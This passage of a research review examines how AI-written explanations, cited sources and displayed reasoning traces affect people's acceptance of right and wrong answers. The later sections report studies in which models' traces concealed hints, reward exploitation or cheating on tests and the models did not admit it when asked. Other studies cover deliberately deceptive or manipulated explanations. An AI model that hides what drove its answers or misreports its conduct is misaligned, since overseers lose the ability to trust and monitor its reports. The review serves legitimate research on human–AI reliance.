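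Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. When responses cited no sources, explanations scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, while answers without explanations scored below 3. Participants valued having an explanation, but their ratings showed no sign that they could tell sound explanations from unsound ones. Their confidence in their own answers also rose, both when Theta was right (from 4.55 to 5.26) and when it was wrong (from 4.92 to 5.47).

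Explanations also made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. They could write one for Theta, although they would not get a reply. When the answer was right and had no sources, an explanation cut the share who did so from 71.4% to 28.2%. When the answer was wrong, the share fell from 65.3% to 27.6%, so people were about as satisfied with an explanation whether the answer was right or wrong.

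It is less clear how much those follow-up questions would have helped. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with the real ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong, and had people repeat the tasks. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right.

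Nine of the 16 participants also thought ChatGPT's responses described more or less faithfully how it had reached its answer. Several participants with technical knowledge of language models disagreed. One said that ChatGPT's explanations describe how a normal person would reach the answer.

### Sources, evidence and contradictions

Links to sources raised agreement with right answers and, unlike explanations, lowered agreement with wrong ones, from 78.2% to 68.2%. At the rates in the table, links alone lead to higher accuracy than an explanation alone if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time, and to lower accuracy if it is right more often.

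Participants clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the model's answer was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Most people who opened a source still agreed with the wrong answer. Participants chose whether to click, so the ones who did may simply have been more careful.

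Links also affected people who never opened them. Many participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible with sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers because sources were missing. The sources in this experiment came from the AI search engine Perplexity and were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented sources might have made wrong answers seem more credible without giving readers a way to find the mistake.

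Kim and colleagues found internal contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. For the question about Brazil, for example, the explanation for the wrong answer included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still did so 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. In the case of Brazil, they only had to compare two numbers to notice the contradiction. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

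An explanation may matter less when the evidence is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window. In early trials, people concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit and asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, rather than whether the claim was true.

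Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group saw nothing more, a second saw a written explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

| Group | Use of right verdicts | Use of wrong verdicts | Share who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
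| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The differences in use of the AI's verdicts were not statistically significant, and discrimination was nearly the same in all three groups, with a *d*′ of about 1. Use of wrong verdicts was four points higher with explanations of the verdict, close to the increase that Kim and colleagues found without sources. The experiment does not rule out an effect of that size, because each group had only about 70 people and the researchers had planned for a medium-sized effect.

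Warren and colleagues found that people who saw a written explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence when checking the AI. This did no measurable harm, possibly because nearly everyone opened at least some of the evidence. Participants could also ask for more research when they were unsure, whereas Kim and colleagues required theirs to choose an answer.

### Neutral and persuasive wording

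If fluent text makes people accept more advice, more persuasive text might make them accept even more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) predicted this before collecting their data, and also predicted that people's accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive.

Half of the 320 participants judged from a short profile whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half judged whether a student would pass a class. In each half, one group of 40 saw only a prediction by GPT-4o. The other three groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word so that people would be more likely to read it. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

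Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.44), but people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation (*p* = 0.03). The increase was not significant for persuasive explanations and was even smaller for extremely persuasive ones. People given extremely persuasive explanations also took the longest to decide, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared.

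These results do not show that persuasive writing is harmless. The prompt for extreme persuasion produced exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off, and more skillful persuasion might have worked better. An ordinary explanation raised acceptance even when nobody asked the model to be persuasive.

Marusich and colleagues then examined why people followed the AI more often without becoming more accurate. Acceptance of wrong predictions appeared to rise at least as much as acceptance of right ones, and more in some groups. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

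Participants' accuracy would probably have changed little in any case. GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases, so a five-point rise in acceptance of both right and wrong predictions would raise accuracy by only two points. An experiment with 80 people per type of explanation could easily miss a difference that small.

Marusich had also worked on the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, where rules did not measurably raise acceptance on a similar income task. The two experiments differed in more than the format of the explanation, so the format may not explain the different results. GPT-4o was no longer current by the time Marusich and colleagues published, but they had newer models write explanations from the same prompts and found the text similar enough to expect people to respond in much the same way.

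### Explanations that defend a false label

The explanations in that experiment always supported the prediction the model had made. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, instead had a model defend labels that the researchers knew were wrong. About half of the 1,192 participants rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia statements.

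Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, calling a true statement false or a false one true. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw an explanation for each. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing a sentence that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The researchers chose the best explanations with an automatic ranking and checked them by hand, so the experiment tested selected examples rather than typical output.

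Deceptive verdicts changed people's beliefs even without an explanation, and adding a deceptive explanation made the effect stronger. In the team's regression model, a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. A deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. All four effects were statistically significant.

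Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may reflect the limits of the rating scale rather than more persuasive arguments. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. Comparing deceptive verdicts with and without explanations avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that the explanation itself had an effect.

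The researchers also examined whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. An explanation can be accurate and still be invalid. In one invalid explanation, the model defended a false headline that said Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour the organization was supposedly launching. Even if the tour were real, it would not show that the organization had announced the event.

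People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid (a difference of 0.35 points, *p* = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference was not significant (0.31 points, *p* = 0.13). The two estimates are almost the same size, so they give little reason to think that logical validity matters only for false headlines. The results suggest that some readers notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion. But that doesn't protect them from a valid argument that starts from a false claim, which they can reject only by knowing or checking the facts.

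The results for headlines are more reliable than those for trivia statements. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), reports results only for the 589 people who rated headlines. The preprint's example of a trivia statement seems to contain an error. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

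### Length and expressed confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied whether people can judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. The probability a language model assigns to each possible answer is a fairly good guide to whether that answer is correct, but users normally see only the text.

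The researchers showed each of their 301 participants 40 questions with a model's answers and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers selected questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

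When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means guesswork. The participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. If the ratings follow normal curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a *d*′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about the reliability of their answers that the explanations did not convey to readers.

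A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data favored no real difference between the two.

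The wording also had a strong effect. People thought an answer was less likely to be correct when the explanation expressed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the second experiment to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's actual confidence. They kept only the cases in which low-confidence answers had uncertain wording and high-confidence answers had confident wording. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

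On the multiple-choice questions, where people also gave their own answers, this did not make those answers more accurate. Participants knew too little to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. A warning that an answer is doubtful can still be useful if the person can look up the answer or ask someone else, but participants could do neither.

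### Explanations chosen with a model of human behavior

Longer or more confident text affects most readers in roughly the same way. A more precise method is to predict how people will react to each possible explanation and show the one expected to lead to the desired decision. Li and Yin (2024) did this in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, using scores instead of prose as explanations. Each score was supposed to show how much a feature, such as a person's age or a word in a text, had contributed to the AI's recommendation.

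Li and Yin first collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: predicting income, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, finding biased texts and finding toxic texts. Participants saw the AI's recommendation together with scores from LIME or a similar program called SHAP, or with altered versions of these scores. Li and Yin then trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the scores. It predicted 65% to 79% of the decisions correctly, depending on the task.

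To produce an explanation for a new case, the researchers started with random scores and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The only other requirement was that the scores as a whole support the AI's recommendation. The method needed no access to that AI, so apart from their overall direction, the scores contained no information about how it had reached its answer.

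Li and Yin first used the method to make people's decisions unfair. On the reoffending task, for example, the scores were meant to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. New participants saw either these scores or the ordinary ones from LIME and SHAP, alongside the same AI recommendations. The manipulated scores made decisions significantly more unfair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks. On the toxic texts, the effect was only marginally significant.

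They then used the same method to help people, steering them toward the decision most likely to be right. Another program estimated that decision by combining the AI's recommendation with human judgments made without AI. People were significantly more accurate with the manipulated scores than with the ordinary ones on every task except the one with toxic texts, where they were already right more than 80% of the time.

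In both experiments, people rated the manipulated scores about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. They could not tell whether the scores were meant to help or mislead them, or that the scores did not describe the AI's reasoning. Li and Yin did not show any group the better estimate directly, so it is unknown whether telling people the more likely answer would have worked as well.

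## Displayed reasoning traces and their summaries

A reasoning trace comes before the model's answer, while a written rationale usually comes after it. Because a language model generates each piece of text from all the text before it, a trace can influence the answer in a way that a later rationale can't. A trace is therefore more likely to show how the model reached its answer, but it may still leave out what determined that answer.

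### How a trace arises and what users see

Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tends to lead to highly rewarded answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this process shapes the trace only through its contribution to the final answer. A trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to avoid training traces to "look nice" if they can. Such training would make a trace more like a one-sided rationale that a model writes to satisfy a reader.

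A calculus problem reproduced by Palod and colleagues shows how a summary can differ from its trace. The trace contains a rule about integrals, doubts about whether the rule always holds, a second derivation of it, the result and a comparison with the answer options. The summary, written by another model, gives the rule and the result in a few lines and leaves out the doubts. It also adds a small mistake, calling the whole integrand symmetric when only its numerator is. The answer is still right, but a reader who found the mistake might attribute it to the model that solved the problem.

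Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can usually read the full trace. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) had full traces from the open model gpt-oss-20b but only summaries from GPT-5. ChatGPT typically puts these summaries in a panel that users can open.

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) note that some of the "thinking" displayed by commercial chatbots contains no reasoning and instead states aims or values, such as being supportive. In their experiment, people asked a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Before the advice appeared, some saw a statement promising empathy and others saw one promising evidence-based guidance. The same instructions produced the advice in every group, yet people found the chatbot warmer after the empathy statement and more competent and trustworthy after the evidence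 statement. The experiment measured these impressions, but not whether people followed more of the advice.

### Acceptance of answers to hard exam problems

Palod and colleagues compared traces and summaries with other explanations on mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates, who knew the basics of these subjects but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Every participant saw eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

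The table gives the acceptance rates, discrimination (*d*′), readiness to accept (*c*, lower when people are readier) and the false-trust rate.

| Shown with the answer | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | *d*′ | *c* | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
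| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided explanation makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table does not support these conclusions for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but practically the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

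The trace and the two-sided explanation also led to the same accuracy, 60.4%, and almost the same *d*′, but people accepted the AI's answers more readily with the trace. The trace helped people recognize right answers, while the two-sided explanation helped with both right and wrong ones. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates with a different AI, the trace would lead to higher accuracy whenever that AI was right more than about half the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would be about 69% accurate with traces and 65% with two-sided explanations.

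None of these differences is well established. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and Palod and colleagues give no significance tests. The seven-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations has a margin of error of about 14 points if every judgment is treated as independent, and the true margin is probably wider because each person made several judgments. The rise of almost 15 points in acceptance of right answers with traces is only just outside its margin of error.

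It is also unclear how a two-sided explanation would expose errors. For the calculus problem, which the AI solved correctly, the case against the answer consisted mostly of possible mistakes that the solution did not contain, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Such an explanation helps only if readers can tell these hypothetical objections from a real one.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. On problems they said they could not solve, they were right 58.9% of the time with traces, 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with only the answer. On problems they said they could solve, they were right 80.0% of the time with only the answer, 63.6% with traces and 61.5% with two-sided explanations. These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that people who know the material may gain nothing from reading the AI's reasoning.

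### Traces that people found helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, although a different model had written those after the AI had answered.

When people found a trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 35.6% of the answers correct, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. The reported percentages imply that, with traces they found helpful, people accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. With unhelpful traces, the rates were about 53% and 22%.

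The unchanged overall acceptance of wrong answers therefore combines two very different sets of judgments. The difference may be because clear traces persuade people and confusing ones make them suspicious. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer may be reluctant to call the reasoning behind it helpful, so the ratings can't show whether the trace influenced the judgment or the judgment influenced the rating. With two-sided explanations, the pattern was reversed, and people were right 64.0% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they did not.

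### Larger experiments with displayed reasoning

A trace may matter more when the reader knows something the AI does not. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide whether to hire job candidates. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI saw ratings of education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. In every round, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's.

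One group saw only the AI's recommendation, a second also saw a brief version of its reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version. The researchers had shortened and edited the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, much as commercial products do.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information as AI | Agreement, extra information | Accuracy gain from extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
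| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When participants had extra information, displayed reasoning raised agreement by about four points (*p* < 0.001), regardless of its length. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning kept people from using what they knew. This may overstate the harm, because the accuracy gain is the difference between the two phases, and reasoning also made people slightly more accurate in the first phase, which left them less to gain. The rise in agreement is firmer evidence, although the researchers do not report it separately for right and wrong recommendations.

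Fernandes and colleagues had 559 participants answer ten logic questions like those on the law school admission test, with an AI that was right on five. People who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.18 questions on average, compared with 6.11 for those who also saw a summary of its reasoning and 5.46 for those who saw the full trace. Summaries and traces both raised trust, from 3.61 to about 3.8 on a five-point scale. People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight questions.

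Compared with answers alone, summaries raised trust without improving performance. This comparison is easier to interpret than the one with full traces, because both groups used GPT-5, while the full traces came from the weaker gpt-oss-20b. The two models gave the same number of right answers to the ten questions, but participants could also ask the AI further questions, which GPT-5 may have answered better. People in the trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer. Their lower score may therefore have little to do with the length of the reasoning.

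Of the groups, the trace group scored closest to five correct answers, the score someone would get by copying every AI answer. In written comments, 35% of this group described relying mainly on the AI for answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Others found the traces a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten them.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the gains that Palod and colleagues found. Their participants could rarely have outperformed the AI and only had to judge its answers. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues were on average more accurate than the AI, so deferring to it could reduce their accuracy more.

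### Mistakes within the reasoning

People can use a trace to catch errors only if they notice when its reasoning goes wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people whether a model's reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Each person saw one picture with a description of a social situation, the model's verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had edited some of the reasoning so that it left out an important step, contradicted itself or included a made-up detail.

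Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the contradictory explanations and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They reported one in 15.5% of the explanations that had no error. Missing steps barely lowered agreement with the verdict (4.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 for sound reasoning). Missing steps were also the most common error in the unedited reasoning that Park and colleagues examined from six models. The researchers had asked participants directly about errors, so people reading for their own purposes might notice even fewer.

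Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error but did not change their agreement or trust. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, however, wording strongly affected how likely people thought an answer was to be right. People may rely less on a model's tone when they already have a moral opinion.

A flaw in the reasoning can also make people reject a correct answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people answers to simple factual questions with either a sound or a flawed rationale. One question was whether Miami is on the West Coast. The flawed rationale placed Miami in California but still concluded, correctly, that it is not on the West Coast, so a reader who noticed the mistake and rejected the answer would have been wrong. Across all questions, people accepted 94% of answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed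 ones.

Adding a sentence that expressed certainty had a similar effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning sounded certain and 84% when it sounded unsure, although it was otherwise the same.

### Testing whether traces are faithful

The reasoning in a trace can be sound without being the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint that favors one option, such as a remark that a professor believes it is correct. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced its answer, and a faithful trace should show that influence.

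*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six types of hint to test whether reasoning traces acknowledge a hint that changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so a longer trace is not a sign of fuller disclosure. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting hints, their traces disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

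Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. Traces acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was framed as information from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was framed as the model's own earlier answer.

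DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice the figure that Yanda Chen and colleagues reported. Young points out that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the criterion for acknowledgment was broader. Scores also depend heavily on the scoring method. For hints that cited a professor, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9% when a language model judged the traces and 97.3% when scoring began with a keyword search. A trace can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion decided the answer. No single percentage therefore measures how faithful traces are in general.

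In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. People who read only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. Young did not test summaries, so these results do not show how often summaries would keep a trace's mention of the hint.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions with ordinary prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each with different reasoning. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that models that cheated on tests often did not mention it in their traces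 and did not reliably admit it when asked.

A model may also settle on a choice before writing the trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied when reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. They could predict the decision with high confidence from a model's internal activity, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often justified the new decision. Choosing whether to use a tool is much simpler than solving a hard physics problem, where the model may need the written steps to find the answer.

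### Faithfulness and correctness

A faithful trace can lead to a wrong answer. All the hints in Young's experiment pointed to options marked as incorrect, so the roughly 7,000 traces that acknowledged them came with wrong answers. These traces could still be useful, because a reader who learns that an answer is based on a professor's supposed opinion has a reason to check it.

An unfaithful trace can also accompany a right answer. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. In its traces, the model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A reader might then find the argument sound and correctly accept the answer, yet wrongly conclude that the model could have solved the puzzle without help. Checking the argument may be enough to decide whether to accept one answer, but predicting how the model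 will do next time requires knowing what produced that answer.

Even a trace that shaped the answer can mislead people about how it did. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from traces and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time. The traces came from simple arithmetic problems, all of which the models had solved correctly.

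In one example, the later sentence gave the length of a sprint as 60 meters. A remark about breaking the problem down step by step influenced that sentence, but deleting an earlier statement of the length made no difference. The length also appeared in the question, so the model could still find it there. The test measures the effect of removing one sentence, which is not quite what most readers mean when they ask which facts an answer depends on.

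People may not notice deliberately false explanations. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with help from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some responses came with ordinary explanations, and others with explanations the model had been told to make up. When people rated the responses one at a time, their trust did not differ significantly. They trusted the made-up explanations less when they ranked responses side by side, but chatbots usually show only one response at a time. The study measured only stated trust, and the researchers could not confirm that the ordinary explanations were faithful.

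## Why an explanation can persuade without informing

Explanations often made people more willing to accept advice without making them much better at judging it. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of them drawn from psychology experiments that involved no AI. The causes can operate together, but they lead to different predictions about which explanations should persuade people, and when.

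### Imagining that the answer is true

A reader may have to assume briefly that an answer is correct in order to follow an argument for it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain or imagine it. Koehler argues that people doing such a task temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and ask how plausibly it accounts for the evidence, so they notice facts that fit it and give other possibilities less thought.

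If this also happens when people read an AI's explanation, their confidence should rise whether the answer is right or wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with Theta, their fictitious chatbot.

However, the people in Koehler's review produced the explanations themselves, while users of an AI only read them. Computer scientists have tended to overlook this difference. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) cites Koehler for the claim that simply presenting an explanation makes people think a statement is more likely to be true, and Tešić and Hahn cite the same review for a similar claim. The effect could be weaker in readers because they can look for flaws from the start, while someone writing an explanation has to take the hypothesis seriously.

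### A reason as a cue

People may also habitually agree to a request that comes with a reason, whatever the reason is. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested this in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* by having an experimenter ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to the request.

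When the experimenter had twenty pages, 24% of people agreed whether or not they heard the empty reason, compared with 42% who agreed when they heard the real one. People apparently paid more attention to the reason when the favor would inconvenience them more. The groups were also small, with about 15 people each for the five-page request.

The experiment became famous, but its replication record is poor. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reports 1,514 citations, many of them unskeptical, and points to four follow-up studies by Folkes (1985), which did not reproduce the original pattern. People were less willing to let someone go ahead who said they didn't want to wait than someone who said they felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason.

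Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) report in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that people in an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) trusted software about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. This fits the idea that an explanation acts as a cue, but trust ratings can be a poor guide to what people do with advice, as the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed.

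### Responding to the words an explanation cites

If any reason served as a cue to accept a recommendation, it would hardly matter which words an AI highlighted. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and judged whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography and was correct for eight of them. One group saw only the recommendations, and two groups also saw highlighted words.

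The highlights came from two models, one trained on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". The researchers picked biographies on which the two models agreed, so every group received the same recommendations. They used a simple type of model to make sure the highlights showed the words it actually relied on.

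In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that people rejected recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlights were gendered than when they were relevant to the job. Participants seem to have suspected the AI of gender bias. But they rejected more of the right recommendations as well as more of the wrong ones, and their accuracy did not improve. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences could be due to chance.

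Perceived fairness was similarly related to acceptance. Participants who rated the AI as least fair rejected 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it as most fair rejected 31%. The participants who rejected more were no better at identifying the wrong recommendations.

The gendered highlights did change who was misclassified. Without highlights, people mistook women professors for teachers 41.3% of the time and men professors for teachers 21.9% of the time. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 10, because people labeled more women as professors and more men as teachers, regardless of their real jobs. An employer who looked only at the gap might conclude that the explanations had helped people find the AI's errors.

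Participants clearly read the highlighted words and considered whether they were a proper basis for a decision. That is a sensible question, but a recommendation can have a proper basis and still be wrong. For example, a schoolteacher's biography can mention research, and an AI that relies on the word "research" will then give a wrong answer even though the word is a reasonable basis for the decision.

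### Fluent text and the feeling of understanding

People often think they understand things better than they do. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets, work. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation and usually rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, where people can easily tell whether they know the answer.

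A smoothly written AI explanation might produce the same feeling of understanding, which readers could mistake for a sign that the answer is right. If so, longer or more polished text should raise confidence even when it adds no information. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also fits the finding by Park and colleagues that participants usually failed to notice a missing step in the reasoning.

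Fluency cannot be the whole cause. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, highlighted words without any prose still raised acceptance of wrong advice on the beer reviews. Marusich and colleagues found no further rise in acceptance when they made the text more persuasive. One possible remedy for the illusion is to have readers restate the AI's argument in their own words before deciding. If a false feeling of understanding is the problem, readers who can't restate the argument should become less confident.

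### Arguments for one answer only

Someone who reads a good argument for an answer has learned something in its favor and nothing against it. Becoming more confident is then reasonable, unless the AI would have argued just as well for a wrong answer. Probability theory makes the condition exact:

odds after reading = odds before × P(such an argument | answer right) / P(such an argument | answer wrong)

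Suppose a reader thinks an AI's answer is as likely to be right as wrong, then reads a good argument for it. The reader believes the AI writes arguments this good for 80% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates is 2, so the reader should now be 67% confident in the answer. If the AI actually writes arguments this good for 80% of wrong answers too, the ratio is 1 and the reader should have stayed at 50%. The reader reasoned correctly, but from a false belief about how the AI produces arguments.

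The belief may come from experience with people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared human advisers with the language model GPT-5. Both chatted with participants about reasoning questions and argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the last round, human advisers persuaded participants 65% of the time when the answer was true and 33% when it was false. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. Arguing for a true answer helped human advisers more than it helped GPT-5, although that difference could be due to chance.

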